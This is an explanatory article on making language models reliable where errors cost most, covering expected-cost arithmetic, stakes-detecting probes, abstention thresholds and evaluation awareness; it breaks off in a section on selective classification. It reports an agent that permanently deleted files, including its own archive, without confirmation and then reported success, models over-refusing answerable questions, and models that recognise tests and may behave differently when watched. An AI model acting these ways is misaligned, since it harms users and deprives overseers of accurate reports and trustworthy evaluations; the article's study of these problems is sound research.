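# Can AI models be made more reliable where errors cost most?

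## What does it mean to make a model reliable where errors cost most?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use these models for tasks in which mistakes have very different consequences. A wrong trivia answer wastes a moment of someone's time, while a wrong drug dose can injure a patient and a wrong command can delete a company's database. Most tests of language models count each of these as one error. Developers might instead focus on making models reliable in high-stakes cases, meaning requests or actions in which an error could cause serious or lasting harm. Whether that works depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether anyone can identify those cases.

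During pretraining, a model processes a vast amount of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions of that text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. After training, the numbers stay fixed while the model answers, but developers can still try to improve its answers with inference-time computation: longer reasoning, several attempts at the same question, or a separate check of the result. An agent, roughly as defined in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is a model equipped with tools for acting, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages.

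Some errors originate in pretraining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a pretrained model will invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Post-training removes many of these errors, but not all. How often a fact appears in text has no fixed relation to how much harm an error about it would do, so a rarely documented drug interaction is presumably more prone to error, like a birthday, than a country capital is.

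A model that makes errors can still be useful if its confidence helps users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a model that gave 80% confidence to every answer, and got 80% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, and users still couldn't tell which fifth to distrust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both calibration and discrimination, which is whether successes receive higher confidence than failures, in 15 models tested as agents. It found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

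A model with a usable confidence signal can abstain by declining to answer or act, asking for clarification, or handing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers.

### Expected cost and average accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Expected cost also takes in what each mistake does. For each kind of case $k$, multiply how frequent it is ($f_k$), how often the model errs on it ($e_k$) and how much harm one error causes ($c_k$), then add up the results:

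$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_k f_k \, e_k \, c_k$$

Suppose a model receives a million requests. In 99% of them an error costs 1 unit, in the other 1% it costs 1,000, and the model errs 5% of the time in both groups. The common requests contribute 990,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 49,500 and the rare ones 10,000 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 500,000. A developer with the resources to halve one of the two error rates would face this choice:

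| | Errors | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50,000 | 95.0% | 549,500 |
| Halve the common errors | 25,250 | 97.5% | 524,750 |
| Halve the rare, costly errors | 49,750 | 95.0% | 299,500 |

Halving the costly errors saves 250,000 units, compared with 24,750 for halving the common ones. But it raises accuracy by only about 0.025 percentage points, so a developer who chose between the two versions by benchmark score would pick the one that saves less.

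If high-stakes cases make up 1% of the total and error rates are equal, the two investments are equally valuable when a high-stakes error is 99 times as bad as an ordinary one. If high-stakes cases are rarer, as messages about suicide are, their errors must be even worse to account for most of the total harm.

A model can score well on a standard measure and still miss serious failures. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports on a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts when a robot's navigation will fail. The model reached 0.943 on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, where 1 is perfect, but it missed 14.9% of the high-severity failures.

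Someone has to supply the costs, which is a weak point of this approach. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigned costs to 15,000 test questions by showing language models four at a time and asking which failure would have the gravest consequences and which the mildest. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with judgments from 25 people, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but it is little evidence of whether one error is ten or a thousand times worse than another, and the arithmetic above depends on that ratio. Rabanser and colleagues score the worst violation in each agent task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, so a high-severity violation counts as only four times as bad as a low-severity one.

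They also do not include safety in their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% can look good in any average. Expected cost is an average too, so it rates such an agent poorly only if catastrophic harm is given enough weight.

### Four ways to concentrate reliability

Developers can train models on the cases where errors do the most harm. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) describes a training method for air traffic control language that gives more weight to mistakes about altitude, heading, callsign or runway than to mistakes about radio frequency or speed. Examples in the most dangerous class count double. This approach assumes that developers can collect and label harmful cases in advance, and that users' later cases will resemble them. It also assumes that more training can fix the error, which is doubtful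 when the model hasn't been given the information it needs.

A model can abstain when its confidence is too low, with a higher threshold for questions where an error would be more serious. This requires confidence scores that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and some estimate of how serious an error would be. Someone, such as a pharmacist, must also be available to take the questions it doesn't answer.

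Using more computation on high-stakes requests helps only if it corrects the errors that matter there. If a model makes the same mistake in all five attempts at a question, comparing them will not expose it. The system also needs a way to decide which requests get the extra computation.

The last way is to restrict or review the model's actions rather than change its answers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but limiting its authority as if it were an untrusted account, with permissions and checks that it cannot waive. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval before any agent deletes production data, applies without anyone having to judge whether a particular deletion is dangerous. But someone must have listed the dangerous actions beforehand, and a reviewer must actually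 read the requests.

Every method except fixed rules therefore needs a way to recognize high-stakes cases, either when developers assemble training data or when a request arrives. A detector's recall is the share of high-stakes cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. In the example of a million requests, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 high-stakes cases but also flag 49,500 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Even if the model handled every flagged case perfectly, the 1,000 missed cases would still carry an expected cost of 50,000, about as much as all the common errors together.

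Lowering the detector's threshold raises recall and produces more false alarms. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard rule: flag a case when its probability of being dangerous exceeds

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN} + C_{FP}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If a miss is a hundred times as costly, the detector should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. The same work warns that the rule fails when the probabilities are badly calibrated, and a chance of 1% is a hard thing to estimate well.

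### Can the expense stay with a few tasks?

Safety measures take money or time, or reduce performance, and AI safety researchers call this burden the alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, counts developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. A common worry is that a company with expensive safeguards will lose customers to a competitor without them.

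In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen (2026) replies that the worry about a safety tax assumes the tax applies equally to everything the system does. Gooen expects less than 1% of tasks to carry the catastrophic risk. If critical tasks are 0.1% of the total and each costs 100 times as much to run, the whole system costs about 10% more. Gooen suggests spending the extra money on inference-time safety measures or on separate, more heavily vetted models.

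The arithmetic is right, but it includes the extra cost only for tasks that are actually critical. In practice, the developer pays it for every task the detector flags. Suppose a detector catches all of the critical 0.1% and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 1.1% of tasks then get the treatment that costs a hundred times as much, and the whole system costs more than twice what it would without that treatment. Gooen's argument therefore needs either a very low false positive rate or a way to identify critical tasks without a detector.

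Gooen also names the main objection, which is that risk may be spread across so many tasks that no small group of them accounts for most of it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) suggests what that would look like in translation. It ranks machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, by estimated risk. The 500 riskiest items in a sample of 3,000 had a major-error rate of 28%, far above the rest. But reviewing the riskiest 20% of the whole collection would catch only an estimated 40% of major errors, and reviewing 40% would catch 63%. The ranking was preliminary and a better one might catch more, but a hundredfold tax isn't feasible when errors are spread this widely.

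Gooen replies that people can organize work so that few steps are critical. Companies, for example, give bank account access to a few trusted people, and everyone else sends them requests. An agent's dangerous actions could likewise go through one narrow, expensive channel. In the discussion under *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asked what "top" tasks meant, since providers already run classifiers on every prompt. The answer was that those classifiers mostly block hazardous questions, such as how to build a bomb, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work that must not go wrong, such as changes to a production database.

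Some evidence suggests that agents' critical steps are already rare. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents take, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures give Gooen's view some support, but they are imprecise. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so the 0.8% includes many harmless actions. Anthropic also looked at each call separately, which would miss harm that builds up over a series of individually reversible steps.

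The bank-account design suits a company that controls its own workflow. It helps much less with a public chatbot, where users type dangerous questions about medication into the same box as recipe requests, and nobody can make them use a separate channel. The chatbot has to rely on the detector to pick out the dangerous questions.

### Better, or only more cautious?

A model can make fewer of its most harmful errors either by getting more of those cases right or by declining to answer them. Pan and colleagues count justified abstention as reliable behavior, which is reasonable because a system that recognizes a gap in its reasoning and calls a person has done its job. But refusing can also do harm. In the worked example, answering a high-stakes request carries an expected harm of 50 units (a 5% chance of an error that does 1,000 units of harm). Refusing all 10,000 requests would prevent 500,000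 units of harm, but it would also deny 9,500 people a correct answer. If going without help harms the people refused by more than 50 units each on average, refusing every request does more harm than the errors did.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether voice assistants change their decisions when a caller's voice gives them reason to, and concludes that judging them by risk alone "rewards paralysis." In an extreme case, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni asked for clarification in 73% of the situations that called for protective action. This made it one of the three safest systems by severity-weighted risk, even though its strict accuracy was 9%.

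One strong model can answer more questions correctly than another and still score lower when the scoring accounts for the consequences of errors. Half of the questions in *UtilityBench* have answers, and models should refuse the other half because information is missing or a premise is false. A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses points according to its consequences, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

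A rough reconstruction from the published rates suggests that Gemini leads mostly because it more often declines the questions that need a refusal, which make up half the test. GPT answered about 2,800 of these questions and Gemini about 600. Gemini also needlessly declined about 1,700 of the 7,500 answerable questions, compared with about 200 for GPT. When they did answer one of the answerable questions, they were right about equally often, 80% of the time for Gemini and 77% for GPT. Lei and colleagues found that the ranking of models holds when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal is between 0.5 and 4 points, begins to shift markedly at 8, and changes substantially from 16 upward, because larger penalties favor models that attempt more questions.

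Training on costly cases can also make a model catch more of them without making it any better at telling them apart from other cases. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2001 result by Charles Elkan that showing a classifier more examples of the costly class is equivalent to moving its decision threshold, so that it raises the alarm sooner. In the robot study, weighting the severe failures more heavily helped logistic regression catch more of them, but it also raised more false alarms on minor ones. A stronger method, XGBoost, caught nearly all the severe failures with no special weighting. To tell whether a model has learned to distinguish the cases better or has only shifted its threshold, developers have to compare error rates at the same coverage or, for a detector, recall at the same false positive rate.

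## Can high-stakes cases be recognized?

A language model's internal activity could carry information about the stakes of a conversation without affecting what the model writes. A model could also rate the stakes accurately when asked, yet otherwise answer a question about chest pain no more carefully than one about a board game. So being able to detect high-stakes cases doesn't show that the model responds to them more carefully, and researchers have had to test that separately.

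### Reading the stakes from inside the model

A model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to detect some property of the text. The model computes the activations anyway, so using a probe adds almost no computation.

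McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect interactions in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples. When they asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few words were enough to tell the two apart, so they asked instead for pairs of situations with the same topic and the same kinds of people but different stakes. In the high-stakes version of one pair, a teacher and students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea. In the low-stakes version, students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and in tones from casual to angry.

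The probe takes its input from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. At that layer each token has 8,192 activations. The design that did best in development, an attention probe, learns two lists of 8,192 weights. One list, $\theta_v$, gives each token a stakes score, and the other, $\theta_q$, determines how much that token counts:

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v \cdot a_s)\right), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot a_s}}{\sum_t e^{\theta_q \cdot a_t}}$$

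Here $a_s$ is the activations of token $s$, the weights $w_s$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In one message, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes, but it gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the whole message low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on six sets of text from other sources: chatbot conversations that included harmful requests, sessions in which a model used software tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful output. GPT-4o labeled these too, and each set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes. The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, so it would score a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on GPT-4o's own synthetic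 examples. A simple classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the outside sets, which suggests that the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector for rare cases can use only the strict ones. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes examples raised a false alarm, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes examples. The best language-model monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and judges it, caught 55%. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

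These results probably overstate how well both methods work. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded everything from 4 to 7, along with examples on which GPT-4o was unsure. Real users send many messages that belong in the middle, such as a question about combining two common painkillers, where the danger depends on a dose the user hasn't mentioned. McKenzie and colleagues also labeled 20 of the remaining examples from each set by hand. Even on these clearer cases, pairs of them agreed on high or low about 78% of the time, and they agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time.

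Some of the probe's mistakes came from surface wording. It gave a high-stakes rating to a message about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors," and changed the rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency." Serious messages could also score lower if they contained humor or hid a harmful request in an ordinary one, as in a plan for three days in Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people on the street.

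Other errors are harder to fix because the relevant information isn't in the text. The probe missed many high-stakes cases in the tool-use set, where the danger often depended on how a company had deployed the model. For example, looking up a stock price is routine, but it becomes high-stakes if someone is about to trade on the answer.

The attention probe did worse than every language-model monitor on the mental-health posts, which is worrying because some of them are serious. It raised false alarms on short remarks with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" The researchers also list as a false alarm a post whose writer mentions suicidal feelings and then politely thanks readers. GPT-4o had labeled that post low-stakes, but the label may well be wrong.

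Training the probe on examples from the setting where it will be used helped a great deal. On the datasets where the researchers tried this, 32 examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, were enough to improve performance, and with more examples the probe overtook the best monitor that relied on a prompt alone. Labeling 32 messages takes an afternoon, but finding 16 high-stakes ones may take longer. If one message in 2,000 is high-stakes, a random search would have to cover about 32,000 messages. An operator would more likely search with the existing probe, which would turn up few examples of the kind it misses.

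None of this shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) offers some early evidence that it might. The experiment identified a direction in a model's activations, a pattern of numbers that can be added or subtracted while the model is writing. Adding this pattern made the model more cautious about low-stakes questions, so that advice on buying a laptop came with a warning to consider long-term financial goals. Subtracting it made answers about quitting a stable job more directive. The pattern clearly affects the model's tone, but it may produce words like "carefully" without representing the stakes, and the laptop advice wasn't any more accurate.

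### What a 1% false positive rate means in live traffic

Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes. In real use the base rate, meaning how common such cases are in all traffic, is far lower. Suppose 500 of every million messages are serious. The detectors' results at a 1% false positive rate would then look like this:

| | Probe | Best language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages caught | 215 | 275 |
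| Serious messages missed | 285 | 225 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| Share of flags that are real | 2.1% | 2.7% |

The probe flags about 10,200 messages, and about 98% of those flags are wrong. Switching to the much more expensive monitor catches an additional 60 serious messages but hardly changes that percentage, because almost all the flags come from the huge number of harmless messages.

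A probe like this is good enough to trigger an inexpensive second check. A larger model could reread the flagged messages for about 1% of the cost of reading all million, and users would not notice the false alarms. An operator could also give the flagged requests more computation or more careful instructions.

A detector that raises about 46 false alarms for every real case isn't accurate enough to trigger a disruptive intervention each time, such as ending the conversation or alerting a relative. If an intervention prevents the harm in every real case, it does more good than harm on average only when that harm is more than 46 times as bad as the harm of a false alarm. Adding a helpline number to the end of an answer may pass that test, since it barely inconveniences the reader. Ending the conversation is harder to justify, partly because it could also hurt the person in danger.

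A second monitor that checked the flagged messages would remove some of the false alarms. If it caught 90% of the serious messages and wrongly kept 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave about 194 real cases and 100 false alarms. But the harmless messages it checks would be ones that resemble dangerous ones, so its false positive rate would probably be higher than usual. At 10%, it would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and only 16% of the remaining flags would be real. It would also never check the 285 serious messages that the probe missed. To catch more of those, McKenzie and colleagues suggest running the probe at a false positive rate of 20% to 40% when it serves only as a first filter. In this example, the second monitor would then have to check 200,000 to 400,000 messages.

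They also built and tested a two-stage system, or cascade. The probe scores every example, a larger monitor also scores those with probe scores closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores for those examples. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task performed as well when it scored only the 40% of examples the probe was least certain about as when it scored all of them.

Choosing the cases nearest the median score depends on the balanced test sets, though. When half the examples are high-stakes, the median falls near the boundary between high and low, where the probe is least certain. But if only one message in 2,000 is high-stakes, the median message is harmless, and the system would spend its budget rereading harmless messages. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule in deployment. In a live system, it would make more sense to send on the highest-scoring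 messages.

For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%, or one false alarm in roughly 4,650 low-stakes messages. The six test sets together contain only about 3,200 low-stakes examples, too few to show whether a detector achieves that rate.

### Asking the model

The model itself can also serve as the monitor if someone asks it how serious a case is, and recent models often judge this well. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of patients to separate a model's estimates from its recommendations. They asked the model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query, which it answered with no memory of the first, they asked what the patient should do.

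The main test had 576 patient descriptions, 64 of them clear emergencies. The models' probabilities ranked the cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but their recommendations varied more. With no instruction about priorities, three of the models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and unnecessarily recommended hospital for 12% to 28% of the other patients. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of the emergencies. Because GPT-5-mini's probabilities ranked these patients well, Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's failure came from how it turned its estimates into advice. However, they could not test the product itself, and it did worse than GPT-5-mini's estimates would predict at any threshold, so the choice of threshold does not fully explain the failure.

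The study also gives a rough idea of how much leaving out ambiguous cases improves the results. In a second test, the researchers added textbook cases and counted patients as emergencies if physicians had been unsure about them. The AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. That is still good, but live traffic contains many unclear cases, and a classifier with an AUROC in this range can have low recall at strict thresholds, as the probe did.

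Models can also predict the consequences of a failure in software work. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. A language model that could see the correct fix rated the consequences of a failed attempt by an AI system as low for a cosmetic problem, medium for a contained malfunction, and high for silent data corruption or a security hole. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then predicted these ratings from the bug reports alone. It identified 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks and rated the other five medium.

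Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, rated only 23 of the 44 high and the rest medium. Claude probably understood the bugs at least as well as Qwen but set the threshold between medium and high differently, which an operator could correct with a few labeled examples. Neither model rated any of the 44 low, and Qwen also rated none of 66 further high-consequence tasks from five other collections low.

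Fewer than half of the tasks Qwen rated "high" were in fact high-consequence, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the tasks that were not. That error rate is tolerable when 15% of tasks are high-consequence, as they were here, but it would be far too high for a chatbot that gets one serious message in 2,000.

He and colleagues also found almost no relation between how serious a failure would be and how hard the task was. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.05, depending on who or what supplied the ratings. A system that puts more effort into difficult tasks will therefore not automatically put more into tasks where failure would be serious.

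### Does a model take more care without being asked?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure their effort by counting tokens. A study by He and colleagues compared that count with the consequences of failure in five reasoning models and found little consistent relation. In some models the correlation was weak or absent, and others often reached their token limit regardless of the task. However, the study compared different tasks, and nobody had told the models how serious a failure would be.

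In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions and told them how many points each question was worth. The models had to score as many points as possible within a single token budget for the whole exam. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, so questions worth more were no harder on average. A sensible student who was short of time would start with the questions worth the most points.

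The models mostly didn't put more effort into the exam questions that were worth more. The correlation between a question's value and the effort it received was 0.00 in the shortest exams, 0.04 in mid-length ones and 0.11 in the longest. A question's position mattered much more. Models tended to work through the questions in the order given and run short toward the end, and in the longest exams the correlation between position and effort was −0.48. When asked to plan, they spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it toward the more valuable questions.

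Exam points are a weak substitute for harm. The experiments tested open-weight models and two from DeepSeek, so the strongest commercial models might do better. Neither experiment measured whether a model reasons for longer about a realistic request when only the harm from an error changes. Still, Fan and colleagues stated the stakes about as explicitly as possible, and the models barely responded to them.

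Models sometimes choose more cautiously when the stakes are higher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. All four frontier models in the study became more risk-averse as the sums grew, while two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. A test with small sums can therefore mislead someone who plans to give the model large ones.

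Models are less consistently cautious in more realistic tasks. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models documents containing a false claim about health, psychology or economics. They used only questions that every model usually answered correctly without the document. The user then asked for either a low-stakes text, such as an update to personal notes, or a high-stakes one, such as an official leaflet. A careful model should be more willing to refuse the leaflet, or at least more likely to point out the false claim. The researchers also compared more and less credible formats, and health with economics. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B shifted toward caution most consistently, but no model did so in every comparison.

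In a simpler multiple-choice version of the experiment, Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict in their reasoning considerably more often than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so when the explanation omits the conflict, the user would see only a confident answer.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) found a clearer average effect across 12 models in professional scenarios, with 93.7% of responses appropriate when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. But the effect varied widely. Of 144 combinations of a model, a profession and a value such as confidentiality, 38 improved by more than 20 percentage points at high stakes and five got worse by more than 20. In one scenario, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will do better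 at high stakes in a setting that nobody has tested.

Some agents respond to whether an action can be undone. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents worked with part of the relevant information missing from view. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four of 13 agents became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act in one version of the test, and three became 29 to 38 points more likely in another. This is sensible, but most of the agents showed no shift of that size. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a starker failure, in which Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. The agent did both without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success.

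### Telling a model that the task is important

If a model doesn't respond to high stakes by itself, a user or a detector could flag them for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested several ways of doing this with seven models on four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote two versions under different prompts, and other language models judged which was better without seeing the prompts.

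Telling models that the task was important and that they needed to do it well improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Ignoring ties, the encouraged version won 77% of comparisons overall, but only 62% in translation. It was also longer, by about 66 words in the incident reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Length can't explain all of the improvement, since a separate model found the incident reports more concrete and the translations more fluent. But the judges were rating quality of writing, which is little evidence of whether a model will get a drug dose right.

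Raising the stakes of success did not improve the models' writing. The researchers first established which outcomes each model ranked highly when it had to choose between them. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving a number of lives, if its text won. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51% of comparisons against texts written for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. Models did write worse when success would fund something harmful. So asking a model to do well seems to work better than telling it how much good its success would do.

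Tests of factual accuracy are less encouraging. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1* that being polite to a model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it, with no good way to predict which. Their third report, from the same year, tested offering the model tips or threatening it on difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally made a significant difference to accuracy, although accuracy rose on some individual questions and fell on others. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reported more reliable gains from choosing a suitable emotional tone for each question than from using the same emotional prompt throughout. That approach requires a system to choose the tone, unlike the popular advice to add "this is very important" to a prompt.

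Telling a model which error is worse works better than telling it that a case is important, at least for decisions. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Most of the larger models also shifted in the requested direction, although the Claude models shifted less than the stated ratios called for, and some smaller models running without reasoning hardly changed. Such an instruction gives the model a different threshold to apply, while "This is important" leaves unclear which error worries the user more.

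### A dramatic scenario may look like a test

Nearly all the evidence on how models behave when the stakes are high comes from invented scenarios, and models can often tell these tests from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a staged crisis may behave better than it would in a real one, or it may behave worse because nothing in a simulation can be harmed. We can't tell from the result alone whether the agent that deleted the documents folder would have been more careful with a real company's files.

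*EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough recent measurement of whether models can distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including coding sessions in which agents deleted data or took other unauthorized actions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one looked like a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could work poorly for another. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each commercial family.

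Some of that ability may reflect writing style. All the models that judged the transcripts rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this. One question in their pool is whether a slightly wrong answer would concretely hurt anyone. The stakes can therefore be a clue that a request is real, since someone usually depends on the answer to a real request.

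These figures show what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. They did not measure how often models notice a test unprompted or whether models then act differently, and they list this as an open problem. Other researchers have found signs that models do notice. Li and colleagues cite a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on how evaluation awareness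 shows up in the behavior of 37 open models. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of this awareness was measured.

When an experiment compares low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a task, the high-stakes version is usually more dramatic, so it may also look more like a test. A model that becomes more careful could be responding to the stakes or to the signs of a test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable a benchmark is as a test alongside its results. Researchers studying stakes could also score how real both versions of each task look, then keep only the pairs that look equally real.

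Probes have a similar problem. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on crises GPT-4o invented, so it may have partly learned what an invented crisis sounds like. Its good results on real medical reports suggest that it learned more than that. But people in serious trouble often write briefly, casually or with a joke, and operators would most need to test the probe on such messages.

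## When should a model decline to answer, and do models do so?

A model that recognizes a high-stakes question must still decide whether to answer it. If it is 90% sure of a drug dose, whether it should give that dose depends on what harm a wrong dose could do and what happens to the patient if the model doesn't answer. A simple rule weighs these two consequences. Researchers have tested whether language models follow it, mostly by telling them how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal are worth.

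### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining costs $C$. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average by answering and $-C$ by abstaining. Answering is at least as good when

$$p - (1-p)L \ge -C$$

Adding $L$ to both sides and dividing by $1+L$ gives the confidence threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

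| Cost of a wrong answer ($L$) | Cost of abstaining ($C$) | Answer if at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 89% |
| 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 8 | 2 | 67% |
| 99 | 50 | 49% |

If abstaining does no harm, the confidence threshold for answering approaches certainty as errors become more harmful. The model should always answer if abstaining is at least as harmful as a wrong answer. High stakes alone don't imply a high threshold, as the last row shows. Someone trying to stop heavy bleeding can die from wrong instructions or from having none, so instructions that are only 50% likely to be right may be better than a refusal.

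A threshold of 99% also requires very accurate confidence. With $L = 99$, a model that is right 99% of the time breaks even by answering. If its stated confidence is 99% but it is right only 95% of the time, it loses 4 points per answer on average. Over 100 test questions, it would make about five mistakes instead of about one, and few tests contain even 100 questions on which an error would be this serious.

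Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 described the reject option: a classifier should decline any case in which its chance of being right falls below a threshold set by the costs. Charles Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others, and the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. The same reasoning gives the rule for flagging dangerous cases, where the cutoff is about 1% if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

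### Guarantees and handovers

To use a threshold, a developer needs to know how often the model is right above it. In selective classification, the developer estimates this by running a trained model on labeled cases it hasn't seen and recording its confidence scores. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the mistakes among cases with confidence scores above it and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this rate under a target, such as 1%, so that the model answers as many cases as possible.

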